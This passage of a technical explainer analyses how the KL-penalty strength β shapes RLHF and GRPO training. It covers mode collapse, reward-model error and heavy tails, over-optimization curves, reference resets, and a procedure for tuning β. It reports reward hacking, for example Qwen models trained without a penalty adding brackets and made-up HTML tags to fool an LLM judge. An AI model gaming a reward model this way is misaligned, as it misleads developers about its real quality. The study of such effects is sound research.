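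They object that when rewards are equal, the optimum never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. That preserves the reference's imbalance but does not worsen it. In one experiment, they rewarded a language model equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, in most cases "1", which the base model already favored. The formula does not predict this. If the reference favored "1" by four to one, the optimum would still give "2" a fifth of the time. The other collapsed runs gave only "2", which no optimum would favor over "1". So the training process must explain at least part of the collapse.

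Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) draw the same distinction in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They attribute the loss of diversity in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimization, because the ideal policy leaves the odds between equally correct answers unchanged. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. They tested it on a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, and GRPO kept both regions with any positive β.

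The disagreement is partly about definitions. Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", meaning that every answer keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. At β = 0.04, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 2 less, the optimal policy makes it about $10^{-22}$ times as likely as the other. This satisfies the first definition, even though the lower-scoring answer would never appear in practice.

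Dymetman adds another cause, that a model may be unable to represent the optimum. In a toy test, the model wrote three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence was correct if its last token matched its first. The model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it couldn't use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences with a different middle token. A model that could represent the optimum also collapsed at low β when training started from the reference, but much less so when training started from a solution at a higher β.

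Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can overshoot. Without a penalty, gradient ascent changes the log odds between answers i and j at the rate

$$p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more common one gets the larger boost and pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable, but this follows only for β = 0. With a positive β, the optimum is unique and keeps the reference odds, although a weak penalty may take a long time to restore them.

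The same formula shows how the best answer can lose probability relative to a worse one. An answer with probability 60% and an advantage of 0.1 has a score of 0.06, while a better one with probability 10% and an advantage of 0.3 has a score of only 0.03. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this effect can be severe. In their example, the reference gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, and training uses exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare before it recovers, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the required result gets closer to the optimum.

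Huang and colleagues recommend using a stronger penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. With a fixed reward, several such rounds can lead to the same policy as one round under a weaker penalty, and each round's optimal policy can be easier to reach.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about reasoning strategies in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their model, as the penalty shrinks toward zero but stays positive, the strategies that training favors keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference policy. With no penalty, only the favored strategies that were most common at the start remain. Strategies that the training problems do not favor disappear in both cases, even if other problems need them.

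Two of the proposed remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust it so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely at the optimum. This suits a choice between "1" and "2", but an idea with 100 acceptable wordings would get ten times the probability of an equally good idea with 10. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This is the older ratio rule from the theory of human choice, so adding a constant to every reward changes the policy. Under both remedies, someone still has to decide which answers count as different.

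### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the learned reward is the true value u(y) plus an error e(y). The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}\,e^{e(y)/\beta}.$$

Lowering β, which is equivalent to raising λ, amplifies errors in the learned reward exactly as much as it amplifies the true reward. A policy trained on a wrong reward therefore makes systematic mistakes that can become more common as λ rises. This is the main practical difference from quantal response theory, where a noisy chooser who knows the true payoffs makes random mistakes that become rarer as λ rises.

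For example, suppose answer A's true reward is 0.5 higher than answer B's, but the reward model overrates B by 0.8, so B scores 0.3 higher. The reference policy gives each answer half the time.

| | Chooses A at β = 1 | Chooses A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser with the true payoffs | 62% | 99% |
| Policy trained on the wrong reward | 43% | 5% |

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a formula for the loss that such errors cause. Measured by the true reward minus the penalty, the loss is β times the divergence of the trained policy from the policy that the true reward would have produced. In this example, the loss is 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 0.1. When the errors are small relative to β, the loss is roughly their variance under the true optimum divided by 2β, so halving β doubles the loss if that variance stays the same.

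Lowering β can still be worthwhile if the signal in the learned reward is strong enough. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, and errors make up a quarter of the variance of the learned reward. By the covariance rule, three quarters of every gain in learned reward is then a gain in true value and the rest is error, so the true value keeps rising as β falls.

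When the learned reward ranks answers in the wrong order, as in the example with A and B, every finite β gives a policy with lower true value than the reference. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) therefore allows λ to be zero or negative, and a negative λ moves the policy away from high scores. The developer would need some evidence about the true reward to know when to use these values.

### Heavy-tailed errors

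The bell-curve example depends on extreme errors being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when they are not. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$e^{tx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

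Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to answers scoring above 1,000 raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead moves 0.01% to answers scoring above 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.001 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above x is $e^{-x}$, gaining 20 through this kind of shift would require a divergence of about 20 nats, however high the threshold.

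The optimal-policy formula fails for the same reason. Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β, so no optimal policy exists, however strong the penalty.

If the extreme scores come from errors, the true value barely changes. In the second case above, the policy scores very well on the reward model but is no better than before, because 9,999 out of 10,000 answers are like the reference's. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the policy's average true value rises without limit as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

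A real model's answers have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and their rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But one badly overrated answer can have a similar effect once β is low enough. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a score 10 higher than all the others. Its probability under the optimal policy is still negligible at β = 1, but it becomes more likely than all the others combined below about β = 0.36, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives almost nothing else. Rewards with a small fixed range, such as win rates or right-or-wrong scores, prevent such a large gap.

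Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha overrated. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests heavy tails were not a problem for those models, although a reward can have light tails and still be wrong in ways that matter. Training may also fail to find a rare, overrated answer even when one exists.

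*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. One version makes the policy proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,(r(y)-t)$ for answers that score above a threshold t and gives the others no probability. The weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. The paper proves that the average reward stays bounded for any fixed divergence budget, provided that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ, up to scale. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the 1/x² tail above. The bound also applies only to the learned reward, so the policy can still favor answers that the reward model moderately overrates.

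## What training runs show about setting the strength

The formula describes the best possible policy for a given β, but developers get the policy training has produced when it stops. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, β also affected how fast and how stably training ran, and these effects were sometimes larger than any the formula predicts.

### Math training at different strengths

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained small language models with GRPO on 8,523 competition math problems. A checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the model could earn up to 1 more for following the requested format. Accuracy in such runs often falls suddenly after hundreds or thousands of steps. When Lu and colleagues raised β from their usual 0.001 to 0.04, this collapse came later, but accuracy was substantially lower.

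The optimum can't explain this loss. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would almost always solve a problem that the reference solves one time in a billion, so both this setting and β = 0.001 should lead to nearly perfect scores on the training problems. The formula doesn't directly apply to the benchmarks, which contain new problems. The stronger penalty must have slowed learning or changed what the model learned along the way. Lu and colleagues think it restricted exploration.

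Whether the penalty helps also depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on grade-school math problems. The reward came either from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a small language model that could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

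| | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability unless it was trained with the penalty. Models trained without it learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge.

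A correct answer earned a reward of 2 in these runs. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer over an equally well formatted wrong one by $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. A penalty that weak should hardly matter at the optimum, yet it improved some results and worsened others. The researchers had not tuned β for these tasks, so a better value might have reduced accuracy less or given more protection.

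### Replacing the reference with an entropy bonus

Rewarding entropy instead of penalizing KL divergence amounts to using a uniform prior, so the developer doesn't need to run a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared the two methods in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* by training Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. Another language model judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

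With β = 0.05 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the KL penalty kept training stable at every model size. At the same learning rate, the entropy bonus led to over-optimization: the learned reward rose while the summaries got worse. Reducing the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilized the smallest and largest models. But the smallest did about as well with no bonus, so its stability came from the lower learning rate. None of the six bonus coefficients made the middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, better than it was before reward training, even at half that rate.

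Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms act once the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back toward the reference. An entropy bonus rewards an answer more the less likely the policy is to give it, so it doesn't pull the policy back. When they penalized entropy instead, the smallest model trained well at the higher learning rate, but the middle one still failed.

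The two methods also differed in strength. Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by the length of the summary so that the model couldn't earn a larger bonus by writing more. The largest coefficient they tried, 0.5, therefore came to 0.0094 per nat for a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length. For any summary longer than ten tokens, every entropy bonus they tried was weaker per nat than the KL penalty.

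A stronger entropy bonus would probably not have worked either, because there are so many nonsense strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over all 53-token strings has an entropy of 573 nats. If sensible summaries have about 2 nats of entropy per token, their total is only 106. With a bonus of 0.05 per nat, the optimal policy would favor nonsense unless the reward model scored it about 23 points lower than sensible text. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 1, did produce unreadable text. Each setting in the Pythia experiments had only one run, so the odd result for the middle size is hard to interpret, but the contrast with the KL penalty was large and consistent.

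### Over-optimization curves

The standard way to study over-optimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, trained policies on the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from the reference policy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

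They fitted simple curves to the gold score, with d as the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the curve was

$$d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

and for picking the best of n samples it was $d\,(a-b\,d)$. The constants a and b depended on the size of the proxy, among other things. The first curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and the second at $d=a/(2b)$.

The theory explains why they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ, the KL-regularized optimum gains σ²/β in average reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$, which is linear in d. If the true values and the errors are also normal and independent, the gold score is linear in d too, with a lower slope. The terms with b in the fitted curves therefore show how far real training departs from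 this case. The curves bend downward, which means that the proxy's errors become more harmful as the policy moves further from the reference.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on other training settings.

Later experiments show that divergence alone does not determine the amount of damage. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a reference, the 1B and 2.8B models reached similar divergences, but only the larger one over-optimized severely. A divergence limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. Ackermann and colleagues found that changing the training method can raise the gold score at the same divergence.

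### Resetting the reference

Their method replaces the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. With a fixed reward, k rounds of training at coefficient β, with the reference reset between rounds, have the same optimum as a single round at β/k, as Ackermann and colleagues also derive. If training reached these optima, resets would have no advantage over a lower β.

The test used Reddit summaries, and a gold model provided both the training labels and the final evaluation. The table shows how often the gold model chose the trained model's summary over the human-written one.

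| | Before reward training | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of six values of β between 0.03 and 0.08 matched the resets when the reference was fixed. Another test kept the original reference but lowered the coefficient to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where a reset would have occurred, which gives each round the same optimum as the resets do. This worked better than a constant β but still fell short of the resets.

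Five rounds at β = 0.3, with the reference policy reset between rounds, should lead to the same policy as one long round at 0.06. The proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The KL-regularized optimum is unique, so at least one of the runs didn't reach it. We therefore can't use the theory of the optimum to predict which of two equivalent settings will work better in practice.

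Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, meaning how little the reward changes when the network's weights change slightly. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, flatness increased, and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately. Each new round therefore began where the reward model was more reliable. This evidence is mostly correlational, and their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which is not how language models choose tokens. Longer rounds gave better results but took many more steps.

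Resets did not help everywhere. On a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the win rates for three model sizes were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Penalizing the size of the gradient, with no KL penalty, did better than either, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. A gradient penalty can therefore also limit over-optimization, but developers must tune its strength too.

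### Does the same β work for DPO?

DPO and reward-based training have the same formula for the optimum, which may suggest that a β chosen for one should suit the other. Yang and colleagues dispute that the methods are equivalent when the reference favors the worse answer so strongly that the optimal policy does too, although the two still share an optimum there. For that to happen when 80% of people prefer one answer and β = 0.1, the reference would have to favor the other by more than about a million to one. That ratio is less extreme than it sounds for whole texts, because if each token has a probability of about $e^{-2}$, seven extra tokens make the preferred answer that much less likely.

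Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck, because each pair influences training less as the policy moves toward the preferred answer. But training normally starts from the reference, where this influence is always half its maximum of 1, and with β = 0.1 it fades slowly from there. If the reference favors the worse answer by 100 to 1, the influence is still 0.39 when the policy reaches even odds.

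In the summarization table, GRPO with a fixed reference beat DPO by 0.5 to 16 percentage points. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO keeps sampling and scoring new answers, so the two can stop at different policies even if they have the same optimum. A developer who switches methods should therefore tune β again.

### Coefficients in recent recipes

In studies that train on learned preferences, β mostly lies between 0.03 and 0.15. Çağatan and Akgün used 0.05. Ackermann and colleagues searched values from 0.03 to 0.10 for summaries and from 0.03 to 0.15 for general instructions. They searched from 0.2 to 0.5 when they used resets, because each reset weakens the total restraint.

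Coefficients for math and reasoning tend to be much smaller. Lu and colleagues took their coefficient of 0.001 from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. They give 0.04 as the original setting in TRL, a widely used training library. Three popular variants of GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) have no KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it in 2025, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability.

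Without a penalty, most of these recipes rely on clipping the probability ratio to limit drift. An update stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by a certain factor. Lu and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28. The limit applies to each batch of answers separately, so a token that became 1.28 times as likely in each of 100 batches would end up about 50 billion times as likely relative to the alternatives. Çağatan and Akgün found that even a clipping range of 0.0001 did not prevent over-optimization in the 2.8B model with an entropy bonus. This is compatible with a theoretical result in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) that clipping has no first-order effect on where GRPO heads when steps are small.

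The remaining limits are the learning rate and the number of steps. In an idealized case, early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each step multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\eta(r_1-r_2)}$, where η is the step size. After t steps without a penalty, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)},$$

which is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.01, stopping after 500 steps gives β = 0.2, and stopping after 1,000 gives 0.1.

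Real GRPO steps do not follow this rule. As described earlier, training without a penalty also favors answers that are already common, and Rad and colleagues find the same effect in a simplified model of GRPO. The number of steps still controls how far the policy moves, but the resulting policy may not match the optimum for any β.

Choosing when to stop also requires a measure of quality. Lu and colleagues checked accuracy at regular intervals and reported the best checkpoints, some from shortly before a collapse. That works when the correct answers are known. If the same flawed judge supplies both the reward and the stopping signal, the developer may not notice the collapse.

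The penalty also changes what happens when a checker makes mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues find that, without a penalty, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but more slowly, while training with a negative J leads to the wrong answers. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code showed the same reversal at J = 0.

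With a KL penalty, checker errors also change the optimum. The average reward for correct answers exceeds that for incorrect ones by J instead of 1, so training multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^{J/\beta}$. For a problem that the reference solves half the time, the optimum at β = 0.5 succeeds 88% of the time with a perfect checker but 73% of the time with J = 0.5. At β = 0.04 both figures are above 99.99%, so the effect is negligible at the small coefficients common in math training.

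### When the program changes the penalty

A training program may not apply the penalty exactly as the formula states it. Programs usually estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and some cap the log ratios because a few extreme ones can make the estimate unstable. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a lower cap reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

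The cap also removes protection against rare, overrated answers. In an earlier example, one answer scored 10 more than any other but had a reference probability of one in a trillion. At β = 1, always giving that answer would incur a penalty of 27.6, far more than the extra reward. Capping the log ratio at 5 nats reduces the penalty to 5, and the best policy then gives that answer more than 99% of the time. A developer who caps the penalty for stability should therefore record the uncapped log ratios too.

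Rescaling the reward is another common change. The standard form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, but it does not rescale the penalty. In the original reward units, the penalty coefficient is therefore β times that standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.04, the coefficient is 0.02 on problems that the model solves half the time and 0.004 on problems that it solves 1% of the time. The coefficient also changes as the model improves. Dr. GRPO, which Ackermann and colleagues used, leaves out this division, so the same β can set different penalty strengths in these two closely related methods.

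### Is the ratio of reward to β enough?

Pitis advises developers to tune only the ratio of the reward scale to β. That ratio alone determines the optimal policy, but training can also depend on the overall scale of the two values. With plain gradient ascent, multiplying both by 10 makes every update ten times as large, just as raising the learning rate tenfold would. Common optimizers rescale the gradient, which removes most of this effect, but a fixed cap on the size of the gradient will still apply more often.

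With standard GRPO, the advice fails for another reason. Multiplying every reward by 10 has no effect because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, but multiplying β by 10 still makes the penalty ten times as strong.

The learning rate and the stopping point matter even when the ratio stays the same. Çağatan and Akgün's smallest model over-optimized at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but trained stably at $10^{-7}$ with the same entropy coefficients. In the comparison of resets with a lower β, settings with the same optimum gave different gold rewards. Pitis's ratio still removes one redundant setting from the search, provided that the program doesn't rescale the rewards, but the developer has to tune the remaining settings.

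### A procedure for choosing β

The theory and the experiments together suggest the following steps.

1. Fix the scale of the reward, and report it along with any bonuses, normalization or caps.
2. Report β divided by the standard deviation of the reward across the reference's answers to the same prompt.
3. Try several values of β together with several learning rates and stopping points, and compare the results on a measure that training did not use.
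4. Measure the divergence from the original model, using uncapped log ratios.
5. Estimate the effective temperature from the log ratios and compare it with the β that was set.

The experiments support the third step most directly. Ackermann and colleagues searched for β separately for each model size in their preference experiments, and they found differences with their gold model that did not appear in the proxy reward. A full search takes a lot of compute, but Liu and colleagues' method of mixing the outputs of the trained and reference models can narrow the range of β first. The method can't predict how stable training will be at a new value.

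Researchers routinely measure divergence, and Çağatan and Akgün used it to track how their runs drifted. It should be measured over many prompts, because Tang and colleagues derive an error bound with one term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, however many answers the model writes for each. Researchers can use the measurement to spot unusual drift, but there is no evidence for a single safe limit for all models.

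The first two steps follow from the theory. They make coefficients comparable across reward scales, since β = 0.05 is a weak penalty if rewards typically differ by 2 and a strong one if they differ by 0.02. None of these experiments tested whether a value of β stated relative to the spread of rewards carries over from one model or task to another. Because training methods matter so much, such a value is probably better used to start a search than to replace one.

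The last step is also untested in these experiments. The regression of log ratios on rewards described earlier gives the most detail, but the divergence alone provides a rough check. If rewards are roughly normal under the reference, with standard deviation σ, the effective temperature is about

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2D}},$$

where D is the divergence reached in nats. Suppose σ = 1 and the developer sets β = 0.05. The optimum would be at 200 nats. If training stops at 20, the effective temperature is about 0.16, roughly three times the nominal value. The approximation fails once the policy gives mostly the highest-scoring answers, because the divergence then stops growing however low β is.

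Stopping training early or measuring the rewards with noise raises the effective temperature, and moving the reference policy lowers it. Capping the penalty or overshooting the optimum would also lower it.

When training has stopped well short of the optimum, lowering β may change little, and the developer could first try training for longer while watching the independent measure of quality. If that measure is already falling, the higher effective temperature from stopping early is an advantage, and a larger β would make the restraint depend less on when training stops.
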